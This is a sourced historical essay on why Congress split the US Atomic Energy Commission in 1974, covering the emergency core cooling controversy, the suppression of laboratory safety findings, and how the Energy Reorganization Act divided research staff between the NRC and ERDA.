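# The 1974 breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission and where its technical expertise went

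## The Atomic Energy Commission and its two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the US government agency that made the country's nuclear weapons and developed nuclear power from January 1947 to January 1975. From 1954 it also licensed the reactors that private electricity companies built. Many people came to think that one agency could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it, and Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Congress gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the laboratories, where most of the government's reactor scientists worked, to a new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the breakup, describes how ERDA became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in October 1977. Ever since the breakup, the NRC has had to get much of its research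 from the laboratories of the agency that promotes nuclear power.

The AEC began as a weapons agency. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history sponsored by the NRC, reports that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the AEC to own all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs) and the plants that made bomb components. Civilian uses were a much lower priority. Five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, set policy by majority vote. The staff reported to them through a general manager, who ran the agency from day to day.

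Eight years later Congress changed course with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened the technology to private companies and gave the AEC two new duties on top of its weapons work: to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry's hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mostly to concern for prestige and only partly to a need for electricity. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop practical nuclear power first, and they wanted atomic energy to have uses besides bombs.

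To encourage companies to build reactors, the AEC offered in January 1955 to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidise further research by industry, and lend nuclear fuel without the usual charge for seven years. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, was the only committee that oversaw the AEC, and by the early 1960s it authorised the agency's entire budget. Its members also wanted reactors built soon, and often complained that licensing caused delays. In 1956 two of them proposed a law ordering the AEC to build six nuclear plants itself, and the bill narrowly failed.

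The officials who wrote the safety rules were therefore under pressure to get plants built. They also knew very little about how reactors would behave. Walker and Wellock list several questions that were still open, including how radiation affects the materials in a reactor, how long steel lasts under stress there, and how water reacts with uranium. The AEC responded by judging each application individually and aiming for rules that were strict enough for safety but wouldn't scare off investors. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

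### Government laboratories, private employees

The AEC was small, and contractors did most of its work. In 1952 it had about 6,700 employees, while its contractors had about 135,000 people working for it. By 1969 the figures were about 7,200 and 125,000. This arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, and DOE still uses it at nearly all its laboratories. The government owns the land, buildings and reactors. It signs a contract with a company or university to run the site, pays the costs and decides what work it wants done. The contractor hires the scientists, so they are not civil servants. When a contract changes hands, most of them stay and work for the new contractor.

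Six of these laboratories matter most for the breakup and its aftermath. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed nuclear weapons and was run by the University of California. Sandia, also in New Mexico, did the engineering needed to turn designs into working weapons and was run by a subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, and Argonne, near Chicago, did both military and civilian research. The chemical company Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge, and a group of universities ran Argonne. Another group of universities ran Brookhaven, on Long Island, which the AEC had founded for peaceful work only. At the National Reactor Testing Station in the Idaho desert, far from any city, the AEC built experimental reactors and occasionally destroyed one deliberately to study the effects.

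The licensing staff had almost no technical facilities. The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in its report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), valued the AEC's technical facilities at $9.7 billion. The licensing side had a single laboratory, in New Brunswick, New Jersey, worth $1.7 million, or less than 0.02 per cent of that amount.

### Separation by degrees

The first big quarrel over the double role came in 1956. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. This type was far more complex and less familiar than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the commissioners in an internal report that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the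 public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he had been invited to the ground-breaking ceremony and intended to go.

The AEC then refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the Joint Committee only if the committee kept it confidential. In August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, adding the word "conditional". Walker and Wellock attribute this to the commissioners' expectation that research would settle the open questions before the plant started up, rather than to indifference about safety. The commissioners were more confident of that than they were that anyone would build reactors without encouragement.

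The affair led the Joint Committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, to have the committee's staff study whether promotion and regulation should go to separate agencies. The staff advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would have trouble recruiting qualified people. Walker reports similar reasoning at the AEC and on the Joint Committee, based on limited knowledge of the technology, a shortage of nuclear scientists and engineers, and the likelihood that two agencies would fight. The concern about recruitment was sound, because a young engineer in the 1950s had good reason to prefer building reactors to reviewing paperwork about them.

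Congress settled for smaller reforms. In 1957 it established the expert panel in law, told it to review every application and publish its advice, and required a public hearing on each construction permit. In 1961 the AEC's commissioners removed the licensing staff from the control of the general manager, who was also responsible for weapons and reactor development. Harold Price, the lawyer who headed the staff, became Director of Regulation and reported directly to the commissioners. In 1963 the staff moved from the AEC's headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to a building in Bethesda, eighteen miles south.

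The direct cause of the move was a lack of space at Germantown, though Walker grants that the move had symbolic value. Both changes were limited. The two sides of the agency still answered to the same five commissioners, who spent about a sixth of their time on regulation, by their chairman's estimate in 1967. Price could advise on the safety of the AEC's own reactors but had no authority over them. The licensing staff grew from 339 people in 1964 to 540 in 1971, in an agency of about 7,000. Walker writes that other offices regarded licensing as a backwater and saw some advantage in keeping it isolated, small and overworked. Distance gave the licensing staff some protection from the officials promoting nuclear power, but it also put them eighteen miles from the colleagues who managed the AEC's reactor research.

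### What happens when a reactor loses its water

That research mattered more and more because of a problem with cooling. Nearly all the plants that American utilities ordered in the 1960s were light-water reactors, so called because they use ordinary water. The uranium fuel sits in thousands of thin metal tubes, which together make up the core. The uranium atoms give off heat as they split, and pumps drive water past the tubes to carry it away. The heat makes steam, which turns a turbine to generate electricity.

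If something goes wrong, control rods move into the core within a few seconds and absorb the neutrons, the particles that keep the atoms splitting. The core still produces heat, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and no one can switch off their decay. This decay heat is 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown and still around 1 per cent a few hours later. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat when it is running, so its core still gives off some 200 megawatts just after shutdown.

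In a loss-of-coolant accident, the water that should remove this heat escapes, for instance through a break in one of the big pipes connected to the reactor. Because the water is hot and under high pressure, much of it flashes into steam and can be gone in less than a minute. The fuel tubes then heat up, swell and burst, and if nothing cools them, the fuel eventually melts. The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) is a set of tanks, pumps and pipes, with its own backup power, designed to force fresh water into the core before the fuel gets too hot. It is hard to get cold water onto very hot metal while steam is rushing out, and in the 1960s nobody had tried it on anything near the size of a commercial reactor.

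The containment, a shell of steel or thick concrete, surrounds the whole reactor and is meant to hold in whatever the reactor releases. The AEC had traditionally relied on such equipment and on distance from cities. But the utilities wanted plants closer to their customers and partly got their way, so safety depended more on the equipment. Meanwhile the plants grew. Dresden, near Chicago, opened in 1960 at about 200 megawatts. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, ordered reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts. Walker calls the manufacturers' method "design by extrapolation", which meant scaling up from much smaller plants without much experience of running them. Peter Morris, who headed reactor licensing, complained in November 1966 that his staff was already "swamped".

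With a small reactor, engineers could argue that the containment would hold even if the fuel melted. The jump in size undermined that argument, because a large core gives off far more heat after shutdown and the containment had not become proportionally stronger. In the mid-1960s, calculations at Idaho indicated that molten fuel from a large reactor could melt through the steel vessel around the core and then breach the containment. The AEC asked a task force under William Ergen, a physicist at Oak Ridge, to investigate. The Ergen report of 1967 concluded that a meltdown was improbable and that emergency cooling would probably work, but that molten fuel could breach the containment if the cooling failed.

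Until 1967, the containment had counted as a separate line of defence that would hold even if emergency cooling failed. After that, nobody could count on it to do so at a large plant, and public safety depended heavily on whether the emergency core cooling system (ECCS) would work. This had to be tested by experiment. The experiments were done at the Idaho site, under the control of the AEC's development side. How much of the Idaho findings reached the licensing staff became an issue in long and bitter public hearings in 1972 and 1973.

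### Two pressures for a breakup

By that time the double role had many critics. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, a growing number of them charged during the 1960s that the AEC's rules were too lax on radiation limits, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. Some of the distrust was deserved. In 1964 and 1965 scientists at Brookhaven updated an older estimate of the harm a severe reactor accident could do, and the AEC feared that its opponents would use the worst-case figures to alarm the public. The agency discussed the study with the nuclear industry but withheld the figures from the public, and it was evasive about whether the study existed. The AEC's own Division of Reactor Development was among those who objected most strongly to publication. Walker thinks the AEC had sound reasons for its fear, but concludes that the commitment to nuclear development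 compromised the integrity of the regulatory programme.

Funding was another grievance. The Senate committee called the licensing side "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side, though its figures support this better for the 1960s than for the 1970s. In fiscal year 1969, regulation received $9 million of the $239 million the AEC spent on regulation and civilian reactor development, or just under 4 per cent. By 1974, when Congress decided to separate the two, regulation received $54 million of $386 million, or 14 per cent, and the staff had grown to 1,400. By then the argument was about trust, and according to the NRC, supporters of nuclear power agreed with its critics that the two duties belonged in different agencies.

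The other pressure had little to do with safety. In 1971 President Richard Nixon proposed a large Department of Natural Resources, which would have controlled policy and funding for the AEC's research but left the rest of the agency, including licensing, unchanged. The bill never got out of committee in the Senate. On 29 June 1973, Nixon's (1973) *Statement Announcing Additional Energy Policy Measures* proposed a single research agency for coal, nuclear power and newer sources of energy instead. The agency would be built on the AEC's scientists and facilities and would lead a five-year, $10 billion programme. Licensing would stay with the five commissioners, whose agency would be renamed the Nuclear Energy Commission. The statement does not mention any conflict of interest and treats licensing as the work left to the AEC after its research moved to the new agency.

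This was nearly four months before the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, so the embargo cannot have prompted the plan, but it did make it more urgent. In a televised address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to consider the research agency separately, before the more controversial parts of the reorganisation. The Senate committee was also worried about energy. Energy research ranked eighth among fourteen categories of federal research, and about 61 per cent of that research money had gone to nuclear fission in fiscal year 1973. Environmental groups told the committee that an agency built out of the AEC might well keep the AEC's preference for nuclear power.

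Both pressures favored splitting the AEC, but they had different implications for its laboratories. Someone who mainly wanted a regulator able to stand up to the promoter might have wanted to give it a laboratory or two, while someone who wanted an energy research agency quickly had good reason to keep the scientists together. The Senate committee described the AEC's employees as "the greatest concentration of scientific and engineering brainpower in the Federal Government". That description did not include the roughly 85,000 people who worked for the AEC's contractors and would go to whichever agency received the facilities where they worked.

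## How safety knowledge was kept from the licensing staff before the split

The AEC's licensing staff had trouble getting answers from scientists in the agency's own laboratories. The AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, whose main job was to develop new reactors, controlled the research budget, the laboratory contracts and the choice of experiments. Milton Shaw ran the division from late 1964 until 1973. He was an engineer and a former aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the US Navy's nuclear submarine fleet.

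### Shaw's case for prevention

Shaw believed in preventing accidents through sound parts, strict quality control and backup systems. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect*, a chapter of the laboratory's official history, repeats his wife's joke that any dog house he built would withstand an earthquake. He thought it was a waste of money to study how an accident would unfold moment by moment when good engineering would prevent it. Herbert Kouts, a physicist who chaired the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in the mid-1960s and later took over safety research from Shaw, remembers this view as common. In *History on Safety Research Programs and Some Lessons to Be Drawn*, Kouts (1998) writes that people thought plants built and run to strictly enforced standards would have no large accidents.

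The licensing staff had to judge what would happen if a pipe broke, and after the Ergen report they could no longer count on the containment to hold. Better pipe standards were valuable because preventing a break would avoid the need for emergency cooling, but the staff could not use them to determine whether a particular cooling system would work.

The companies that built reactors mostly sided with Shaw. In February 1968 their representatives told the licensing staff and the Advisory Committee that they already had enough information for current designs. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed federal spending for the president, asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was already licensing so many reactors as safe. The licensing staff therefore weakened their own case for more research each time they granted a licence, but holding one up brought complaints from the Joint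 Committee.

For a big AEC experiment, the oil company Phillips Petroleum was building a small reactor in Idaho called LOFT, for Loss-of-Fluid Test. Researchers would break a pipe on purpose to see whether emergency cooling worked. In 1967 Phillips expected to start the tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but by early 1970 Shaw's division expected them to start in late 1974. Shaw had insisted on strict quality standards because a faulty part could spoil the results, and construction stopped completely from May 1968 to October 1970. Phillips objected that a reactor built to have an accident did not need to meet the standards of a commercial plant.

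Idaho National Laboratory's history, which is not a neutral source, blames Shaw for the delay. Walker also faults Phillips's management and points out that the AEC had changed the aim of the experiment in 1967, which meant redesigning the reactor. While the licensing staff waited for the results, utilities were building dozens of large plants.

### Money for the breeder

Shaw cared most about the breeder, a reactor that turns the common form of uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it uses. The commissioners and the Joint Committee also wanted it. When the budget tightened in the late 1960s, Shaw cut safety research on water-cooled reactors and spent more on breeder safety. Walker reports that AEC spending on water-reactor safety fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Spending on breeder safety rose from $5.2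 million in fiscal year 1969 to $7 million in 1970.

In 1972 Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, published a series of articles on nuclear safety. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1974 account by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel that favours the AEC's critics, summarises his findings. From 1965 through 1968, the AEC diverted or failed to spend $12 million, or 8.5 per cent, of the money Congress had appropriated for reactor safety research. Gillette indicated that Shaw's office had spent some of the money meant for conventional reactors on developing the breeder.

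Other sources support part of this. The Idaho history also reports that the AEC held back money that Congress had appropriated. But the $12 million includes unspent money, so it does not show how much the breeder got. Some people in Idaho believed that Shaw was taking money from LOFT in particular, but Walker found that LOFT's funding rose gradually and that other tests suffered more. The commissioners supported the way Shaw divided the money, so Walker thinks that even loud protests from the licensing staff would have been futile.

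### Who could talk to whom

According to *Seventies*, an unsigned history of reactor safety, Gillette's series also alleged that Shaw's division was indifferent to the licensing staff's need for technical help and forbade researchers to contact that staff directly. Researchers in Idaho were nervous about talking to outsiders. Idaho National Laboratory's history recounts that several would meet Gillette only in secret, after dark in a side street in Idaho Falls, before taking him to a colleague's house.

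If there was a ban on contact, it was not absolute. On 27 May 1971, researchers from Idaho met at O'Hare airport in Chicago with members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and officials from licensing and from Shaw's division to discuss safety research. According to the committee's minutes, *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (1971), Stephen Hanauer, the licensing staff's technical adviser, said the staff were getting considerable help from Idaho. The staff paid for some of this help from their own budget, which Hanauer said was too small for the coming year. Most likely, contact was possible when Shaw's office approved of it or when the need was urgent, and risky otherwise.

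The official channel between the two sides had nearly stopped working. In 1965 the AEC had set up a steering committee so that Shaw's division and the licensing staff could coordinate research, but by the time of the Chicago meeting it had not met for a year. Andrew Pressesky, Shaw's deputy for safety research, told the meeting that his division spent less than $1 million a year on direct support for the licensing staff and did not feel obliged to maintain a "sufficient" research programme. Hanauer said he had recently needed $100,000 moved to a more pressing question. Shaw's division had been slow to help, though he got the money once it was clear that he absolutely had to have it.

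Pressesky argued in his defence that nobody had singled out emergency cooling as needing research until tests revealed a problem in late 1970. A member of the licensing staff replied that the staff had given the division considerable guidance. Some of this friction would exist in any agency. George Kavanagh, Shaw's superior, told the Joint Committee in 1967 that researchers are always disappointed when a regulator still has questions after an expensive experiment, and that regulators are always disappointed by how long the experiment took and how little it settled.

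David Okrent, a member of the Advisory Committee, thought the problem was more fundamental. He told the Chicago meeting that if the development side of the AEC could choose to work only on what it considered important, safety research needed another source of money.

### The semiscale tests

The tests Pressesky had in mind were part of the preparations for LOFT. Researchers in Idaho had built "semiscale", a model of the cooling circuit of a pressurised-water reactor. In this type of reactor, the more common of the two light-water types, high pressure keeps the water from boiling. Electric heaters replaced the uranium fuel and simulated its decay heat. The simulated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a commercial reactor.

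The researchers ran four tests in November and December 1970. Each time they heated the core, opened a break in the circuit and let the hot water escape, which engineers call the blowdown. They then pumped in emergency water. To their surprise, steam pressure inside the vessel kept this water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break. In February 1971 the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, which had taken over the work from Phillips, reported that the emergency water had provided "little or no cooling".

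The semiscale tests did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a commercial reactor, because the test equipment was too different from a real plant. A commercial pressurised-water reactor has two to four cooling loops, so if a pipe breaks in one, emergency water can still reach the core through the others. The semiscale equipment had only one loop, which was the one broken in the tests. Its size and the shape of its channels were also unrealistic.

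With no full-sized test to go on, manufacturers and the AEC relied on computer programs to predict how emergency cooling would perform. Tests on a small and fairly simple model showed that these calculations were unreliable, because the same methods failed to predict what happened in it. One scientist who worked on the tests said they were still fairly sure they could flood a real core, but could not say how large the margin of safety was. The licensing staff needed to know that margin to decide whether a plant was safe enough.

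Unwelcome results were also coming from Oak Ridge, where researchers were heating fuel rods to see how the metal tubes would behave without water. Tubes that swell can block the channels between them and keep water out. The industry's experiments had suggested they would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but at Oak Ridge the swelling could exceed 100 per cent. Manufacturers also maintained that the tubes would survive if they stayed below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,480°C). The Oak Ridge team found that they became brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or after 35 minutes at 1,950. Brittle tubes can shatter, and if the core collapses, water can't circulate through it properly.

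### Rules in a hurry

Harold Price, the Director of Regulation, told the Advisory Committee in March 1971 that his staff were no longer sure they could testify that emergency cooling was adequate at several plants awaiting permits. Price asked a task force under Hanauer to review the question within a month, and wanted no public discussion before then.

Hanauer, the official in charge of deciding what the tests meant for the safety of American reactors, soon found out how little control he had. Pressesky told him that eight of the twelve researchers doing supporting work for LOFT would lose their jobs before the end of the fiscal year without more funding. Hanauer also learned, only by asking, that nobody could repeat the tests, because the Idaho team had taken the semiscale equipment apart to build a better version and there was no money to reassemble it. "Where else are we in trouble and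 don't know it?" he asked.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and at first did not even tell the Joint Committee. Two of the committee's members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho, and on 26 May the *Washington Post* put the tests on its front page. In June the commissioners issued "interim criteria" that every plant had to meet. The fuel tubes were not allowed to get hotter than 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit (1,260°C) in a loss-of-coolant accident, and manufacturers had to assume that any emergency water injected during the blowdown would be lost. Hanauer's task force had not finished its work, and some of its members considered the computer programs unproven. Walker concludes that the commissioners acted quickly mainly for political reasons. They faced congressional hearings, and more than fifty applications for plants were under review.

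The AEC had also left its best-informed people out of preparing the criteria. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, later complained to the AEC's chairman that the laboratories had not been closely involved. The AEC cancelled the funding for Oak Ridge's fuel-rod experiments the same month the criteria appeared. William Cottrell, who headed the laboratory's safety research, wrote that he and his colleagues were "astounded". In December 1971 he wrote to the new head of licensing, Manning Muntzing, that Oak Ridge was not certain the criteria would ensure effective cooling. One of Cottrell's superiors then telephoned AEC headquarters to ask for the letter back, saying it was only a draft, though Cottrell later testified that it was not.

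By then some outsiders knew what the Oak Ridge researchers thought. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, had joined the case over a licence for a plant near Boston. Three of its members, the economist Daniel Ford and the physicists Henry Kendall and James MacKenzie, visited Oak Ridge in November 1971. They were surprised to find that the laboratory's experts largely shared their doubts. They took home a pile of AEC reports that were not secret but had not circulated widely.

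### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

In December 1971 the board considering a licence for the Indian Point 2 plant, north of New York City, announced that it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant one. To avoid having the same argument over every plant, the AEC held a single national hearing on the emergency cooling criteria. It opened in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. *Seventies* puts the transcript at more than 22,000 pages, while Kouts, who had to read all of it, remembers about 26,000.

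The opposition was a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, with the UCS as its technical arm. The AEC did not let the coalition subpoena documents or witnesses. The Advisory Committee did not take part in the hearing. Its chairman, Siess (1972), told the AEC in a letter, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, that the committee gave the public its advice only in written reports that all its members could support. But after the coalition threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the AEC released most of the internal memos the coalition wanted. The coalition also received other documents in unmarked envelopes.

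Some of the memos came from within the licensing staff. Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that assessed the performance of safety systems, and his deputy Robert Colmar had written to Hanauer's task force on 1 June 1971, before the criteria came out. They argued that nobody could predict the performance of emergency cooling confidently enough to base licences on it. At the hearing Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". By then Rosen had lost his post and become an adviser, and Colmar had asked for a transfer. The AEC had thus disregarded experts on the licensing staff too, and Shaw's control of the laboratories did not cause this part of the problem.

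The Oak Ridge witnesses were Cottrell and P. L. Rittenhouse, the metallurgist who had run the cancelled fuel-rod work. Rittenhouse's written testimony was bland, but under questioning he sharply criticised the criteria and said many of his colleagues had similar reservations. When the coalition's lawyer asked who they were, he took out a list and read 28 names into the record.

The most direct evidence that knowledge was withheld came from J. Curtis Haire, who managed nuclear safety research at Aerojet Nuclear, by then the main contractor in Idaho. On 4 April 1972 he testified that his reports went to Shaw's office before publication, and that his team had been forced to leave out nearly all discussion of what the semiscale tests meant for emergency cooling in real reactors. The published reports therefore contained the measurements but hardly any of the researchers' views about why they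 mattered.

Shaw testified the next day and accepted the word "censoring". He argued that contractors' reports should contain facts and not speculation, which is a defensible rule for a laboratory whose results might make the news. Haire testified again and said that Shaw's office was restricting open discussion and not correcting technical mistakes. He believed the office wanted to avoid having to answer the public's questions, and said Pressesky had told him so. Haire later lost his post and took charge of "program development". The company denied that this was a reprisal, but its president had warned that employees whose comments damaged relations with the AEC might lose their positions.

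Shaw testified that the criteria were adequate and that no important experimental data were missing. Ford, who had never studied physics at university, asked which documents he had based this judgement on, and Shaw could not recall any. He also failed to identify the main source of data on how water cools a core as it refills, a series of experiments he believed he had started. Primack and von Hippel suspect that Shaw wasn't very interested in the safety of conventional reactors.

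Kendall of the UCS told the hearing that the laboratories' experts knew enough but nobody was listening to them, and that outsiders could say freely what the experts could not. The testimony of Haire, Rittenhouse and Cottrell supports this. The evidence is much weaker for the UCS's other conclusion, that the hearing was a "watershed event" because no earlier one had let the public examine how the AEC made its safety policy. That claim comes from the UCS's own assessment of the proceedings, which the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, holds on paper.

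Kendall and Ford also argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing any water-cooled reactors. Many of the experts they relied on did not go that far. Rosen, one of the harshest critics inside the AEC, had told the Chicago meeting in May 1971 that it was an acceptable risk to let reactors run until the LOFT results came in. The manufacturers mostly wanted to weaken the rules, while the licensing staff proposed tightening them slightly.

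In autumn 1972, while the hearing was still under way, the AEC told its licensing boards to disregard the cooling question and proceed with seventeen new plants. Kendall concluded that the outcome had never been in doubt. The commissioners issued their final decision in December 1973. Kouts recalls that he and Herbert MacPherson of Oak Ridge drafted it, and that the commissioners published the draft word for word. The resulting rule, known as Appendix K, was deliberately cautious about what the computer programs could assume.

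The decision also promised a research programme to better support those assumptions, so that the AEC could relax the rule where the evidence allowed. People in the field called this "paying off the mortgage on the power reactor program". The country already had the reactors but still lacked evidence that their emergency cooling would work. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued to have twenty plants shut down or run at lower power until that evidence was available, but a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal in May 1975 (*Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

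### Ray takes safety research away from Shaw

In May 1972 Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, where Oak Ridge is located, proposed taking safety research away from Shaw. James Schlesinger, the AEC's chairman, and the senior members of the Joint Committee supported Shaw, and the proposal failed. In January 1973 Nixon moved Schlesinger to the Central Intelligence Agency, and Dixy Lee Ray became chairman. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, counts Schlesinger and Ray among several appointees from outside the nuclear establishment: Schlesinger was an economist, Ray a marine biologist, and Muntzing a lawyer from the telephone industry.

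Ray waited a few months, then in mid-May 1973 took all safety research on conventional reactors from Shaw and gave it to a new Division of Reactor Safety Research, leaving him with the breeder reactor. She won the Joint Committee's approval. The trade press reported that safety researchers in Idaho were "dancing in the streets". Shaw threatened to quit, and a few weeks later he resigned at Ray's request.

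She chose Kouts to run the new division, though he says he tried to avoid the job. He had joined Brookhaven in 1950 and, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Herbert J. C. Kouts 1919-2008* (2011), had headed its experimental reactor physics group and later its reactor physics division. Kouts asked for money for research, arguing that the licensing staff needed an independent way to judge what applicants told them. He called this work "confirmatory research", meaning research that checks an applicant's safety claims rather than develops a design. He got the money, and the programme grew rapidly.

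In 1973 Kouts called a meeting of safety researchers, but only a few came, from a handful of laboratories. When he asked them to describe their work, nobody spoke. Kouts recalls that they were afraid to discuss it after the hearings and that he had to harangue them. He told them that he needed to hear what they were doing and that there would be "hell to pay" if they did not start publishing it. A few then began to talk. A small number of papers appeared over the following months, and many more came later.

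Kouts told this story twenty-five years later, and his memory was not perfect. In the same talk he says Nader's lawsuit led to the hearings, but Nader joined the campaign only in January 1973, a year after they opened. His account of the silence is easier to believe because it fits Haire's testimony and the secret meeting in Idaho Falls. The fear later faded, and in September 1974 the division held another information meeting, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1974) used in reviewing the research programme.

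The AEC had fixed a good deal of the problem before Congress acted. The official who chose the safety experiments was no longer responsible for building a breeder reactor and saw himself as working for the licensing staff, and researchers could publish. Ray made these changes without a new law, about six weeks before Nixon proposed the reorganisation that would end the AEC.

But a later chairman could undo the reform, and Schlesinger had defended the old arrangement only a year earlier. The new division still answered to commissioners whose duties included promoting nuclear power. Primack and von Hippel argued that the commissioners and the Joint Committee had encouraged or condoned the neglect of safety, so moving a division beneath them left the main problem untouched. The reform also left laboratories dependent on the development side for much of their other work, and they did not join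 the NRC when Kouts's division moved there in 1975.

Ray's reorganisation also failed to restore trust in the AEC, even among its own researchers. Sixteen months later, in September 1974, a respected technical leader at the Idaho laboratory resigned in protest, and the *New York Times* printed his accusations against the agency on its front page.

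## How the 1974 Act divided staff, money and laboratories

A few weeks after that resignation, on 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act. Few in the government opposed it. *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file Ford's staff assembled for the signing, lists fourteen agencies that recommended approval or had no objection. The AEC, which the bill abolished, was among those recommending approval.

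In section 2 of the Act, Congress promised to separate licensing from the AEC's other work in a way that assured "adequacy of technical and other resources" for both. That would be difficult, because nearly all the AEC's laboratories and test equipment served the development side.

### Everything Congress did not mention

Congress divided the AEC between two new agencies by function, without listing its possessions. Section 104 of the Energy Reorganization Act gave ERDA all of the AEC's functions except those that the Act assigned elsewhere. Under section 302, staff, property, contracts, records and unspent money went with the function they served. Laboratories that worked for the development side therefore went to ERDA, since no other clause assigned them elsewhere. The transfer sections do not name Oak Ridge, Argonne or any other national laboratory.

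Section 201 gave the NRC the AEC's licensing and related regulatory functions, the officers and offices responsible for them, and the functions of the boards that heard licensing cases. Research staff needed a separate clause because Kouts's safety research division, which Ray had created the year before, was still in the part of the AEC that was going to ERDA. Congress left the decision about the division's staff to the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. The NRC would get whichever staff the director considered necessary for research "for the purpose of confirmatory assessment".

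ERDA also received parts of other agencies, because its job was to develop every kind of energy. The Department of the Interior transferred its coal research office, six research centres that worked on coal, oil and gas, and a programme on underground power lines. The National Science Foundation passed on its work on solar heating and geothermal power. Permanent employees who moved kept their grade and pay for at least a year.

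Congress abolished the AEC partly for a legal reason. The administration's bill would have kept the agency as the regulator under a new name, with the same five commissioners. The Senate Committee on Government Operations wanted the Senate to vote on the commissioners again, because their job would now be purely regulatory. It also wanted political balance, since all five were Republicans. But a law removing the commissioners might have been unconstitutional, because Congress has no general power to dismiss presidential appointees. The committee avoided the problem by abolishing the AEC and creating a new commission, which in its view did not change how the AEC's powers were divided.

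### Three drafts of the research office

The administration's bill offered the regulator little help with research. ERDA would cooperate in setting priorities for the safety studies it did for the regulator. According to the Senate committee, the regulator could have used only ERDA's staff or outside contractors under the bill, much as the licensing staff already did. In 1973 the House passed a version that let the regulator do or commission the research it needed and required other agencies to help at cost. The Senate introduced the idea of a separate research office.

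The Senate committee approved its own version of the bill by ten votes to none on 29 May 1974. It was worried about the growing number of defects and shutdowns at nuclear plants. The AEC attributed nearly half of these to possible faults in design or manufacture. The committee thought the separation would be incomplete unless the regulator had its own research capability. It therefore proposed an Office of Nuclear Safety Research, whose director would have the same rank as the head of reactor licensing and direct access to the commissioners.

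The committee wrote that this office should be "considerably more than a skeletal staff of evaluators", because otherwise the weaknesses of the existing system would continue. It promised the regulator its first "in-house research capability".

According to the same report, the committee wanted to move only the 54 managers in the AEC's safety research office. Outside contractors did all the research, mostly in AEC-owned facilities. The committee expected nearly all of the 54 to move to the regulator and all of the facilities to go to ERDA.

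A research manager decides which experiments to pay for, chooses a laboratory, and reads the results. Much of the earlier trouble had come from leaving these decisions to Shaw, whose main concern was the breeder reactor. With its own managers, the regulator could decide what to study and publish what the researchers found. But it still had no staff who could run the experiments, such as breaking a pipe in a test reactor or heating a fuel rod until it burst.

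The committee wrote that the regulator should be able to manage or conduct its own research, not just judge other people's work. But it estimated that creating both new agencies would add only about $4 million a year to the government's costs, most of it for the regulator's technical work.

A group of senators and representatives then reconciled the Senate's bill with the House's. They kept the research office, renamed it the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, and preserved its director's access to the commissioners. They also wrote that the NRC's senior manager must not be able to suppress information the commissioners needed.

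The conferees, however, reversed the Senate's default on staff. The Senate's wording would have sent the regulator everyone who worked mainly on checking the safety of licensed reactors, except those the budget office thought ERDA needed. The final Act gave the NRC only those the budget office thought the NRC needed. The conferees said they did not want ERDA "raided" for researchers, and they asked the budget director to consider whether either agency could recruit new people instead.

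Only 54 managers were at stake, so the new wording can't have changed where many people went. But it does suggest that the conferees worried more about losses at ERDA than at the NRC. The Senate's version would have moved researchers to the NRC unless there was a reason to keep them at ERDA, and the Act reversed that default.

### What "confirmatory assessment" meant

The conferees explained the phrase in their report, a copy of which is in the White House file. They took their definition from Ray, who had told a House subcommittee that the regulator would have "an independent capability for developing and analyzing technical information" in support of licensing. The conferees added that they did not intend the NRC to build laboratories or duplicate ERDA's research, although Ray's wording could easily describe an agency with its own laboratory. The NRC would get its findings from ERDA and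 other agencies.

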